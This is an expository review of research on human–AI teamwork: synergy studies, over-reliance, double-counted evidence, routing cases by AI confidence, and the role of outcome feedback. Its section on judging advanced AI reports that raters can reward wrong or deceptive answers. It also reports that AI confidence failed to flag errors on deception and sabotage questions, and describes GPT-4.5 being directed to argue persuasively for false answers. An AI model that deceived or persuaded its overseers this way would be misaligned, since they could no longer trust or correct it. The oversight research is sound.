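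People can also improve work that has no single right answer. In *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024), 99 people worked with a GPT-4o agent on travel plans, data analysis and surveys of related research. They preferred the team's result to that of an agent working alone in 86% of comparisons for travel plans, 74% for data analysis and 66% for research surveys. Part of this advantage came from users being able to tell their own agent what they wanted, while the agent working alone had only the original request. The study had no human-only condition, so its results can't show synergy.

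Besides sending messages, people changed the shared work directly in between 21% and 32% of their actions. In data analysis, the agent wrote and ran most of the code, and people mainly suggested further questions. In the research surveys, people often had to give step-by-step instructions, and they were least satisfied with that task. Shao and colleagues found that communication failed in 65% of sessions, for example, when an agent didn't tell the user it had finished.

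In a separate test, a language model played the user, and teams had at most 30 steps. Teams finished fewer tasks than agents alone but usually did better on those they finished. If unfinished tasks count as zero, the best GPT-4o teams scored lower than the agent alone on travel plans (0.49 against 0.52) and data analysis (0.39 against 0.40), and higher only on research surveys (0.64 against 0.56). Real users finished every task, which suggests that the simulated user was part of the reason teams left tasks unfinished.

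Interaction can help agents on some tasks and hurt them on others. *RealCLI* (2026) compared programming agents that received complete instructions at the start with agents that worked interactively. Success rates differed by only 0.6 points, but with interaction, 17.9% of runs changed from failure to success and 18.5% from success to failure. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since an agent may also get different results when it repeats a task under identical conditions. Interaction also made the work longer, with 1.4 to 3.6 times as many tool calls, depending on the model.

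*HAS-Bench* (2026) found a net gain from giving the human side more control over a GPT-4.1 agent. In coding, the team solved 19 tasks it had previously failed, but failed 6 it had previously solved. In research, it gained 8 and lost 7, which is no clear improvement.

### When should a model ask for help?

A model needs less of a person's time if it asks for help only when it is likely to fail. In *Fail Fast, or Ask*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) tried to predict failure from the length of a model's written reasoning, because models tend to write more when a question is hard for them. They used 500 difficult mathematics questions and sent those with the longest reasoning to a human expert.

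Qwen3 235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, got 2.8% of the questions wrong. When Zellinger and Thomson set aside the 7.5% of questions with the longest reasoning, its error rate on the rest fell to 1% or less. DeepSeek R1's error rate fell from 5.8% to about 4% when they set aside the same share, and to 3% when they set aside 20%. The method didn't help with OpenAI's o3.

No people took part in this study, which assumes that the expert answers every question instantly and correctly. Qwen3 made 14 errors in total. At an error rate of 1%, about 5 of them were among the questions it kept and about 9 were among the 38 it passed on. It had answered about three-quarters of those 38 correctly, so a real expert who did worse on these hard questions would have lowered the overall score. Zellinger and Thomson call this danger "accuracy drag" and recommend choosing experts by how well they do on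 questions the model finds difficult.

A similar signal could reduce inspections in a long task. Suppose it flags a fifth of the segments in the 100-step example, and these include two-thirds of the faulty ones. A person who inspects only the flagged segments and catches 80% of the faults in them would catch 53% of all faulty segments. About 62% of runs would succeed, and the person would inspect about two segments per run instead of eleven.

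Asking for help too late can also cause a task to fail. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) varied how many times an agent could fail before it asked an expert. In a game, the agent always succeeded at crafting a wooden sword with a limit of up to five failures. Crafting a stone pickaxe takes more stages, and success dropped sharply once the limit exceeded three. After that many failures, the agent was often in a situation it couldn't recover from.

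Models are not yet good at predicting what people will do with the outputs they receive. In Hayati and colleagues' recordings, professionals used 66% of the agent's outputs unchanged, modified 19% and rejected 15%. GPT-6 scored 51% when predicting these responses, measured by F1, which penalises both missed cases and false predictions. An agent may also receive no information about what happened to its work. For example, one architect took a floor plan from Claude and rebuilt its walls in separate design software.

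### Who does what in AI-assisted research?

Research projects are long and often have no fixed list of steps. METR's *RE-Bench* (2024) compared human experts with AI agents on seven machine-learning engineering tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with a total of 32 hours over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agents. Based on these results, a team might once have let an agent make quick early progress on a research project and then had a person take over.

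Those results are out of date, because the time horizons of the best agents have since grown to 12 hours or more. If experts still overtake agents on such tasks, they probably need much longer than eight hours.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI used its own metrics to judge that it had such a system, as Fortune (2026) noted, and all the figures that follow are self-reported.

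Agents became more successful between January and July 2026, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI concludes that agents still need considerable steering. The figure doesn't show how many of these tasks would have failed without intervention, because an intervention could be anything from rescuing a failed experiment to stating a preference. The figure also depends on an AI classifier's judgment of which tasks succeeded.

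People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to train larger models or release them. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. Agents have taken over more of the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding sessions to help colleagues with their experiments. Fortune describes OpenAI's goal for March 2028 as a system that could choose its own research questions with less human input. Such a system would take over part of the work people still do.

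Close supervision is already difficult at this scale. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. A researcher who did nothing but supervise would have only about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work.

Google's AI co-mathematician shows more clearly what people contribute, although the results come from its developers, who mostly describe successes. The mathematician Marc Lackenby used it on an open problem in group theory. One agent wrote a proof, and an AI reviewer found a gap in it. Lackenby saw that the strategy was clever and realised he knew how to fill the gap. The system then completed the proof, and he generalised the result and added examples. A final AI review found two minor issues, which he fixed.

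In two other cases, people contributed mainly before and after the AI's work. Gergely Bérczi wrote an introduction to his problem, with known methods and directions to try. The system produced proofs of two conjectures, which people were still checking when the paper appeared. Semon Rezchikov supplied relevant papers and settled on a precise version of his question with the system. It then found a proof of a key lemma, which held up when checked. It also helped him see quickly that another idea didn't work, and he said he could otherwise have spent a week on it.

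The system can also do much without human help. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, it answered 48% correctly with no human input beyond the question, compared with 19% for the Gemini model it is built on. This was a record in May 2026, though later models have far surpassed it. The system used much more computing than a single model normally would, so its reviewers and parallel attempts may explain only part of the gain. Lackenby's idea completed a proof that the AI reviewers had rejected, but there was no run in which the agents continued alone, so we don't know whether they would have found the idea themselves.

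## Can people find the AI's errors?

A person can improve on an AI only by recognising which of its answers are wrong, and in many experiments people do this poorly. They reject good advice, accept bad advice, and treat advice that repeats what they already know as new evidence. Some researchers therefore want to decide in advance which cases go to the AI and which to people. That works only if something other than human judgment, such as the AI's confidence, can identify the doubtful answers.

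### Too much trust and too little

*Over-reliance* means following an AI's advice when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. The same person can do both. Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree on 100 scans, with the AI right on 70 and the doctor right on 30. The doctor follows the AI on 70 of the 100 scans but can't tell which ones it got right. On average, the doctor then accepts 21 wrong answers and rejects 21 right ones. The team gets 58 scans right, but would have got 70 right by always following the AI.

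This doctor follows the AI exactly as often as the AI is right, so the overall level of trust looks perfect. Encouraging more trust would reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance. To beat the AI, the doctor has to keep their own answer mainly when that answer is right, a condition Campagner and colleagues call human correction.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also go wrong through correlation neglect, the double-counting of evidence that they share with the AI. The MIT researchers who studied this error in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* have since added trust to their model. In the new version, by Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, a person and an AI each hold some of the clues to a yes-or-no question. The *overlap*, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.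 A person who ignores the overlap simply adds up the evidence:

total evidence = person's evidence + β × AI's evidence.

Evidence here means the logarithm of the odds that the answer is yes, and β is the person's trust in the AI. The person counts all of the AI's evidence at β = 1 and half of it at β = 0.5.

Each member's capability, τ, sets its accuracy when working alone, which is Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The AI's advice makes this person more accurate only if

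τ_A / τ_H > (β + 2λ − 2) / β.

A second formula gives the capability above which the AI alone outperforms the team. Synergy is possible only between these two points. The table shows both points for a person who is right 80% of the time alone.

| Overlap | Trust (β) | Advice helps if the AI's accuracy is above | AI does better alone above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50% (chance) | 85.8% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 50% (chance) | 84.2% |
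| 90% | 1 | 77.4% | 80.8% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 74.3% | 80.6% |

When the AI shares 90% of its clues with the person, the team can outperform both only if the AI is almost exactly as accurate as the person. Lower trust lets a weaker AI help, because the person double-counts the shared clues less, but the AI also overtakes the team slightly sooner as it improves. Kong and colleagues conclude that full trust is not always the best target.

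MIT's press release, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (WebWire), states that a team with a lot of overlap will do worse than either member alone, and that a more capable AI makes this worse. Under the formulas, however, the team never does worse than both members, because advice harms only a person who is better than the AI, and the AI outperforms the team only when it is better than the person. When β is 1, double-counting lowers the person's accuracy by at most about 1.4 percentage points compared with working alone. Making the AI more capable does harm only while it is much weaker than the person. If the overlap is complete, an AI that is about 69% accurate does the most harm to a person who is 80% accurate, and a better AI does less.

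Kong and colleagues then fitted the model to data from ChatBench, an earlier experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers answered first alone, then with help from GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Across 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% with AI help, but neither pairing showed synergy. Workers with GPT-4o reached 85.1%, while GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%. Workers with Llama reached 79.5%, which was not distinguishable from the 78.7% Llama scored alone.

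The estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. It was highest in mathematics, at about 20%, and close to zero in moral reasoning. The workers' trust was estimated at 0.285, so they gave the AI's evidence little more than a quarter of the weight it deserved. At that level of trust, double-counting can make a person worse than working alone only if the overlap exceeds 86%. ChatBench therefore could not have shown the harm that the press release emphasises. The data rule out the possibility that workers ignore overlap completely, but little else.

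The low trust figure may partly reflect a lack of information instead of distrust. Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the AI's evidence by its accuracy over up to 50 attempts at the same question, but the workers saw only one conversation and could not know how often the model would have given the same answer.

To see how much better trust in the AI could help, Kong and colleagues replaced the workers' final choices with a statistical rule based on the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on the question. With GPT-4o, the rule chose the AI's answer in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers, and raised accuracy by 2.6 points, which was still just below GPT-4o alone. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers, apparently because reading Llama's answers had helped them spot some of its mistakes.

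### Radiologists with a better AI

Overlap should be larger when a person and an AI work from the same image. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays. Sometimes they saw only the image, and sometimes they also saw the AI's probability for each disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was trained on about 250,000 X-rays and did not have access to the histories. The researchers scored the radiologists and the AI against the combined judgment of five experienced chest specialists.

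The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them could have improved by copying it. But showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Showing them the clinical history did help, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions. They became more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues explain this with two errors. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its reading and their own as independent, though both came from the same image. Giving the AI too little weight could only have reduced the benefit of its advice, but counting the same evidence twice can make radiologists less accurate than they would be without the advice.

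Counting the same evidence twice is more dangerous when a prediction is uncertain, because it can change the diagnosis. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a shadow on the X-ray raises the probability to 30%. The radiologist and the AI both see the shadow, and both say 30%. If the radiologist then counts the shadow twice, she arrives at 62% and changes her diagnosis from "no" to "yes". If both had said 95%, double-counting would have made her more certain without changing the diagnosis.

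Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for the best way to divide cases between radiologists and the AI based on the AI's prediction, allowing for the cost of radiologists' time. The best choice was usually the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and rarely a radiologist with the AI's advice. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own judgment, an assisted radiologist would be the best choice for many more patients. The recommendation depends on how radiologists behave now, which training might change, and on the tool, an image classifier from 2019.

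### Giving some cases to the AI and others to people

The same approach works well for checking facts. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), online participants judged whether statements were true. For each statement, they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true and a link to a web search.

Let x be the AI's stated probability, and let V(x) be the share of statements that people classify correctly after seeing it. If the AI is calibrated, it is right at a rate of max{x, 1 − x} when it decides alone. The rule is then to let the AI decide whenever

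V(x) < max{x, 1 − x},

and to give the case to a person otherwise. For example, suppose people are right on 90% of the statements that the AI calls 95% likely to be true, and on 75% of those that it calls 60% likely. The AI should decide the first group and people should decide the second. A person who combined evidence perfectly would never fall below the AI's own accuracy, so there would be no reason to automate anything.

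Participants were less accurate than the AI alone when it was confident. In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Moehring said that people sometimes overrode the AI even when it gave a 95% chance that a statement was true. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and give people the rest along with its estimate. This did significantly better than letting the AI decide everything, and better than letting people decide everything, with or without the AI's help. But it worked about as well when people didn't see the AI's estimate for the uncertain cases, so nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases rather than from people and AI considering the same case together.

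*A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2024) is more convincing than most studies because the researchers tested their predictions. They estimated V(x) in one experiment, used it to forecast the accuracy of five policies, and then tried all five on new participants. They planned to recruit 2,000 people for this second stage. Every forecast was within 1.6 percentage points of the result.

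Fact-checkers and radiologists both gave the AI too little influence. The fact-checkers did so because they overestimated their own knowledge, although their estimate of the AI's knowledge was roughly accurate. The radiologists undervalued the AI's readings but were roughly accurate about the quality of their own. A hospital might therefore show its radiologists the AI's track record, while a fact-checking organisation might do better to show its staff their own.

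Agarwal and colleagues also estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o. The best policy would still send some statements to people, though far fewer, and would be barely more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. The estimate uses the original participants' behaviour because nobody has repeated the experiment with the newer model.

### Does seeing the AI's reasoning help?

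An AI's confidence can't reflect facts it never received. A manager who has interviewed a candidate knows things that an AI that has only read the résumé does not, and should overrule the AI when those things matter. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether people do this better when they can see how the AI reached its recommendation.

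In the experiment, 752 people played hiring managers. Each candidate had ratings for education, experience and personality fit, and the right decision came from a formula that gave personality fit the most weight. For the first 20 candidates, participants saw only education and experience, as the AI did. For the next 20, they also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI could not see it. For each candidate, participants made a decision, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then decided again. One group saw only the recommendation, and the others also saw either a brief or an extensive version of the AI's reasoning.

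| Reasoning shown | Agreed with the AI, first 20 | Agreed with the AI, next 20 | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Seeing the AI's reasoning made people more likely to agree with it, even when they knew it lacked the most important fact. Longer reasoning was no more persuasive than short reasoning. Learning about personality fit also improved accuracy less in the groups that saw reasoning. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning led participants to rely less on knowledge that only they had.

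The evidence for greater agreement is strong, but the loss of accuracy is harder to judge. The last column compares accuracy on the second 20 candidates with accuracy on the first 20. The AI judged the first 20 better than people did, so seeing its reasoning made people slightly more accurate on them. Their smaller gain is therefore partly due to a higher starting point. Even the group that saw the most reasoning gained 15 points from information the AI didn't have.

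The researchers also never told participants whether their decisions were right, so participants couldn't learn how often a convincing argument led to a bad hire. Berger and other researchers reanalyzed 74 earlier studies and found that explanations were associated with synergy only when participants received such feedback.

### Judging the work of advanced AI

Errors matter especially when people supervise an AI more capable than they are. Developers train models partly on human ratings, and a rater who can't recognise a wrong or deceptive answer may reward it. A second model could help by pointing out flaws for the rater to check.

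In 2024 OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to criticise computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* reported that such critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and raised fewer false alarms, so they were useful mainly for rejecting bad criticism. Whether that counts as synergy depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed bug.

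Later work extended the idea from code to other kinds of output. A 2025 study led by Rishub Jain found that people and AI together could judge the factual accuracy of text better than either alone, but that simply showing people a model's output often didn't help. In 2026, Xu and colleagues, including Jain, tested whether this advantage carried over to other tasks. Their 1,886 questions cover knowledge, factual accuracy, reasoning about long documents, and detecting deception. They set aside 300 factual questions because GPT-5-mini answered nearly all of them correctly, and reported results on 952 of the rest.

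GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of these questions, and a majority vote of people was right on 49.9%. The researchers then tried *hybridization*, which takes the AI's answer on some questions and the people's on others, depending on how confident each is. The best version scored 69.3%, which is 0.4 percentage points (about four questions) more than the AI alone. The study was far too small to establish a difference of that size. The researchers estimated that it had a 5.4% chance of detecting one, barely more than the 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists.

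People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a team that always chose the right answer when either had it would have scored about 78%, nine points above the AI alone. Hybridization achieved about a twentieth of that possible gain because the AI's confidence was a poor guide to its errors. On the deception questions, the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Assigning cases by the AI's confidence worked for fact-checking, but here it failed on the task that matters most for supervising an AI that might mislead people.

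The errors followed patterns. In one set of deception questions, people noticed attempts to manipulate someone, while the AI noticed technical threats. In another, people caught warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, and the AI caught sabotage hidden in routine operations. A better way of sorting questions could use these differences.

### Two candidate answers, or smaller questions

Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of assistance on questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. In one, *top-2 assistance*, people saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. This raised people's accuracy on the 122 test questions from 28.4% to 38.3%. The AI alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question.

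Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the questions the AI had answered correctly and by 5.3 on those it had got wrong, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance, but even a careful reader would have improved less on the questions the AI first got wrong, because its second answer might also have been wrong. When its first answer was right, people always had the right answer in front of them. Better evidence of over-reliance is that people tended to settle on the first suggestion and dismiss the second, including when the second was correct.

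The other method was *subtask delegation*, in which people answer only the parts of a question where the model's confidence is low. People's accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts, 10 points on a web-search task and 18 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. People contributed little to the gain on long texts, where they received only 0.5% of the subtasks.

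Delegation scored 0% on all three sets of questions about deception. When a conversation was about gardening, for example, the model's questions to people were about gardening. None of its questions were about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. On a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by 41.7 points.

On the hard questions, choosing between people's and the AI's answers based on confidence beat both the people and the AI when the researchers analysed each person's answers separately, whether or not people had assistance. The advantage was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used the majority vote instead.

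### Could better tools or training help?

These experiments tested particular ways of giving advice to people with little or no practice in using it, so better methods might produce larger gains. One option is to give advice only where people need it. Forbes India's *Designing AI that keeps human decision-makers in mind* describes a simulated hiring experiment by Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess in which each participant made 25 decisions. Those who received recommendations only on cases where people were likely to be unsure or wrong made the most accurate decisions, ahead of people with no recommendations and people with a standard algorithm designed only to predict well. This is good evidence that the choice of cases matters, but for synergy the team would also have to beat the algorithm alone.

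A developer could go further and train an AI on the cases that people get wrong, as Kong and colleagues and Moehring both suggest. In Kong and colleagues' model, reducing the overlap always helps a person who double-counts, even if the AI becomes no more accurate. Nobody in these studies has built and tested such an AI.

Training people has had mixed results. Hussein Mozannar and other MIT researchers developed a lesson that gradually introduces people to an AI's strengths and weaknesses, according to NSF, the US science funding agency. MIT reports that only half of those who received such training formed an accurate picture of the AI, and even they were right only 63% of the time. Some learned correct rules about when to trust the AI but didn't follow them.

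A formula can avoid that problem by combining the human and AI answers, so nobody has to find the AI's errors. Felipe Yáñez and his team used one that weights each judgment by confidence. *Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone*, from the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior, reports that the combination can beat both members, even on tasks where the AI is already better than people. But the formula needs confidence ratings that help indicate whether an answer is correct, and GPT-5-mini's ratings did not do this on the deception questions.

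For such tasks, Xu and colleagues suggest using tools that read the model's internal activity to detect when it is confidently wrong. They also want to repeat their tests with specialists, since all their participants were members of the public. Specialists would probably do much better on the science questions, where lack of knowledge is the main obstacle, but it is less clear that they would be better at noticing deception.

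## Does fast feedback make teams better with practice?

People learn how much to trust an AI when they soon find out whether its answers were right, and they rarely learn it otherwise. Knowing this can help a team perform as well as its better member. To outperform both members, people must also learn which of the AI's answers to reject, and there is only tentative evidence that feedback teaches them this. Fast feedback also helps AI work without people. And people who rely on AI may lose the skill that made them useful to the team.

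### Two benefits of feedback

Feedback during a task stops later work from building on an error. Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right in a 100-step task, and a test identifies every faulty step so that the model can resume from there. If the test runs after every step, the task takes 101 steps on average. If the test finds each fault only after ten steps of work, the average is 110 steps, and with a fifty-step delay it is 138. If the only test is whether the finished work succeeds, the model has to start again after each failure, and the average rises to 273 steps.

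The other benefit is learning about the AI from *outcome feedback*, which means finding out the right answer or actual result after a decision. The hypothetical doctor reads 70% of scans correctly, and the software reads 85% correctly. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 11 of the first 30 scans. The software is right in 71% of disagreements, so if the doctor learns the right answer each time, there is about a 93% chance that the software will be right in most of those 11. Thirty scans are therefore usually enough to show which of them is the better reader.

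If the doctor responds by always following the software, the team's accuracy rises from 77% to 85%, which only matches the software alone. To get above 85%, the doctor has to learn which readings to overrule, and that takes longer. If the software is weak on a kind of scan that makes up a tenth of cases, the doctor will see only about three in the first thirty, too few to reveal a pattern.

### Where people can learn from experience

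Robin Hogarth, Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer (2015) distinguished "kind" learning environments from "wicked" ones. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, apply this distinction to human–AI teams. Learning is easier in a kind environment because feedback is accurate and prompt and people can see the features that predict the answer. A wicked environment lacks at least one of these conditions, which makes learning harder. A programmer who runs a test after each change works in a kind environment, while a recruiter works in a wicked one because nobody finds out how the rejected candidates would have done.

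When feedback comes late, people also have to work out which decision caused the result. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied this with a naval battle game. The 26 players each had five aircraft to deploy over seven minutes, with one AI advising on defence and another on attack. Players changed their approach more after a bad game than after a good one. But they often failed to identify the decisions that caused the loss, and they tended to blame one of the two advisers.

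The study is small, and it did not vary the timing of feedback. Players could also see a running score during each game, so the feedback was not entirely delayed. The study shows that people misjudge causes in a chain of decisions, but not how much they would benefit from faster feedback.

### Ten studies out of seventy-four

Berger and colleagues reanalyzed the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis to see whether participants had a chance to learn. PNAS published the reanalysis in October 2026, according to Max Planck Neuroscience's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026).

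Participants rarely had much chance to improve. The typical study had one session with 30 trials, no practice and no outcome feedback. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback, and none tested its effect by giving it to some participants and not others. Another review of 124 studies of human–AI decisions found feedback in only 6.

The reanalysis therefore compares studies that gave feedback with studies that did not:

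| Studies | Outcome feedback | Measured effects | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Yes | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| All | No | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| With AI explanations | Yes | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| With AI explanations | No | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value, if the statistical model is right. Only the last interval excludes zero, so the clearest result is that teams do worse than the better of the human and the AI alone when the AI explains its answers but nobody reveals the correct ones. Whether teams with feedback outperform both remains uncertain.

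The difference between studies with and without feedback was 0.34 overall (−0.01 to 0.69) and 0.60 among those with explanations (0 to 0.94). These are separate estimates, so they do not exactly match the gaps in the table. Berger and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit models where feedback matters and models where it does not. A value of 1 favours neither. The factor was 2.4 for all studies, which is weak evidence that feedback matters, and 21 for studies with explanations, which is strong evidence. For studies without explanations it was 0.59, which slightly favours no effect.

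Berger and colleagues suggest that people need feedback to check whether the AI's explanations are a sign that its answers are right. Without feedback, a plausible explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, as it did for the hiring managers who saw Gemini's reasoning.

### How much can these comparisons show?

Studies that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. One of the ten, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, deliberately used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, which leaves more room for synergy with or without feedback. It also contributed the most measured effects, 36 according to the reanalysis's supplement. The supplement's counts for the ten studies add up to 68 instead of 98, so this one paper supplied between about a third and a half of the results with feedback.

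Berger and colleagues tried to rule out such differences by adding each of the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues had examined, and feedback was still positively associated with synergy. Those factors include whether the human or the AI was better alone, but a label of better or worse would not show how close the two were.

The 24 effects behind the result for explanations with feedback come from only four papers. One is again *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, whose comparison does not fit the proposed mechanism well. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) re-examined that paper's experiment on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Teams beat both the people and the AI, but explanations did not observably improve their performance. Explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. If feedback had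 taught participants to recognize bad explanations, explanations should have helped overall.

The studies also provide almost no evidence about how the speed of feedback matters. Participants learned the right answer after every trial in 94 of the 98 measured effects, and after every 30 trials in the other 4. The reanalysis compares immediate feedback with none, so it can't show whether feedback after a day or a month would work as well.

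The estimates may be too low because most of the studies report only average performance over all trials, including early ones, before participants had learned anything. Berger and colleagues found three datasets with trial-by-trial results. In these, people followed a better-performing AI more closely over time when they had informative signals about it, but not otherwise. This is direct evidence of learning, but not of synergy, since following a better AI more closely only brings a team nearer to the AI's score.

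### When researchers vary feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of experiment that the 74 studies lacked. Students answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four discussions, it was either always right or always wrong. The researchers randomly chose which students would learn the correct answer after each of these discussions.

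In the last discussion, the model always argued for a wrong answer to a question the student had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The table shows how often the model persuaded students to give up their right answer.

| The AI's record in the first four discussions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

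Without feedback, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row was at least as persuasive as one that had been right, and the ten-point difference between them could be due to chance. With feedback, students had learned whether to trust the AI after only four questions. Their trust started high and fell when the AI was wrong, instead of growing slowly as it proved reliable.

Feedback also made students more likely to accept a wrong answer from an AI that had been right until then. Among students with feedback, 67% accepted the AI's one wrong answer, compared with 38% of those without. With 39 to 61 students in each group, a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. Students had learned how reliable the AI had been, but not how to recognise its mistakes. If an AI is nearly always right, this kind of trust will raise a team's average score, but the team will also accept more of the AI's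 rare errors, so its accuracy will approach the AI's without exceeding it.

An earlier version of the experiment used final questions that students had been unsure about. When the AI had given four right answers, with feedback on each, it persuaded 96% of students of a false final answer. Even after four wrong answers, it persuaded 61% of students on the final question. Across all groups, accuracy on that question was 51% before the discussion and 47% after it.

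In the first discussions of the two early experiments, before the AI had any record, students could sometimes detect a bad argument by themselves. On questions they felt confident about, the AI changed their minds 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 57% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. On questions they were unsure about, the difference disappeared. People therefore seem to need some knowledge of the subject to judge the AI's argument.

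Jones and colleagues measured reliance, not synergy, and few real assistants are always right or always wrong. But their finding about missing feedback has some support from *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on AI recommendations in which participants received no feedback and showed no overall learning across trials.

### Learning how sure to be

Seeing the right answers may not teach people how confident to be. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices looked at images of white blood cells and estimated the probability that each was an immature cell, which can be a sign of cancer. They saw the right answer after each of the first 100 images. Almost half of their estimates for those images were still at most 10% or at least 90%, although they classified only about 70% of the cells correctly. The paper cites earlier research which found that outcome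 feedback does not improve people's calibration.

The novices then practised with predictions from an AI that was 94% accurate, and finally took a test without the AI or feedback. One group had seen the AI's original probabilities, which were more cautious than its accuracy justified. This group's calibration error fell from 0.063 to about 0.04, where 0 is perfect. It did not fall in the groups shown well-calibrated probabilities or plain labels. Accuracy rose by 3 to 4 percentage points in all three groups.

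From the cautious display, people probably learned to give less extreme estimates in general, more than they learned which cells were hard. That could still help a team that combines answers by confidence. But every group had the same feedback in the first phase, so the experiment does not test the effect of feedback.

*Learning in Human-AI Collaboration* (Jiang, Argote and Singh, 2025) distinguishes between learning *from* an AI, which means taking something useful from it into one's own work, and learning *about* an AI, which means learning how much weight to give its advice. In the experiment, 288 people predicted house prices with different kinds of AI. An AI with simple, visible rules helped people make better predictions of their own later, while an AI with hidden or more complex rules made people less likely to dismiss good advice.

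The best design therefore depended on the participant's ability. Less able participants did best with visible rules of moderate complexity. The most able did best when the rules were hidden, since they had less to learn about house prices and were more inclined to discount advice. Explanations plus feedback may therefore not be the best combination for everyone.

### Feedback also helps the AI

The conditions that let a person learn quickly often let a machine learn too. A programmer who sees a test fail can fix the code, and so can an agent that runs the same test. In the LongCLI-Bench experiments, test results and retries produced most of the improvement that agents made with human help. Fast feedback improved the agents but left people less to contribute.

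Developers can also use feedback to train the AI. The two AI advisers in Parakh and Feigh's naval game had learned by reinforcement learning, a method that makes a program more likely to repeat actions that earned a good score. The game's score gave players a rough guide to their mistakes, and it also gave developers a training signal for the AI each time they ran a simulation.

Records of past outcomes can also replace human judgment. A doctor who gets prompt feedback may learn after hundreds of scans that the software is unreliable on one kind of image. A hospital that stores the same results can use them to fit a rule that sends those images to a doctor and leaves the rest to the software, or to retrain the software.

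Slow feedback does not necessarily protect the human role, because developers can train a model on experts' judgments when outcomes are late or expensive to obtain. For the blood-cell AI, researchers combined and adjusted skilled annotators' probability estimates, then trained the model on the results.

Fast feedback therefore helps a team most when it reaches the person but is hard to automate, as when the architect reworked Claude's floor plan in separate software. A person may also learn enough from a few cases where a model would need many. These are reasons to expect people to keep contributing in some jobs, but none of these experiments measured how much a person and an AI each improve from the same feedback.

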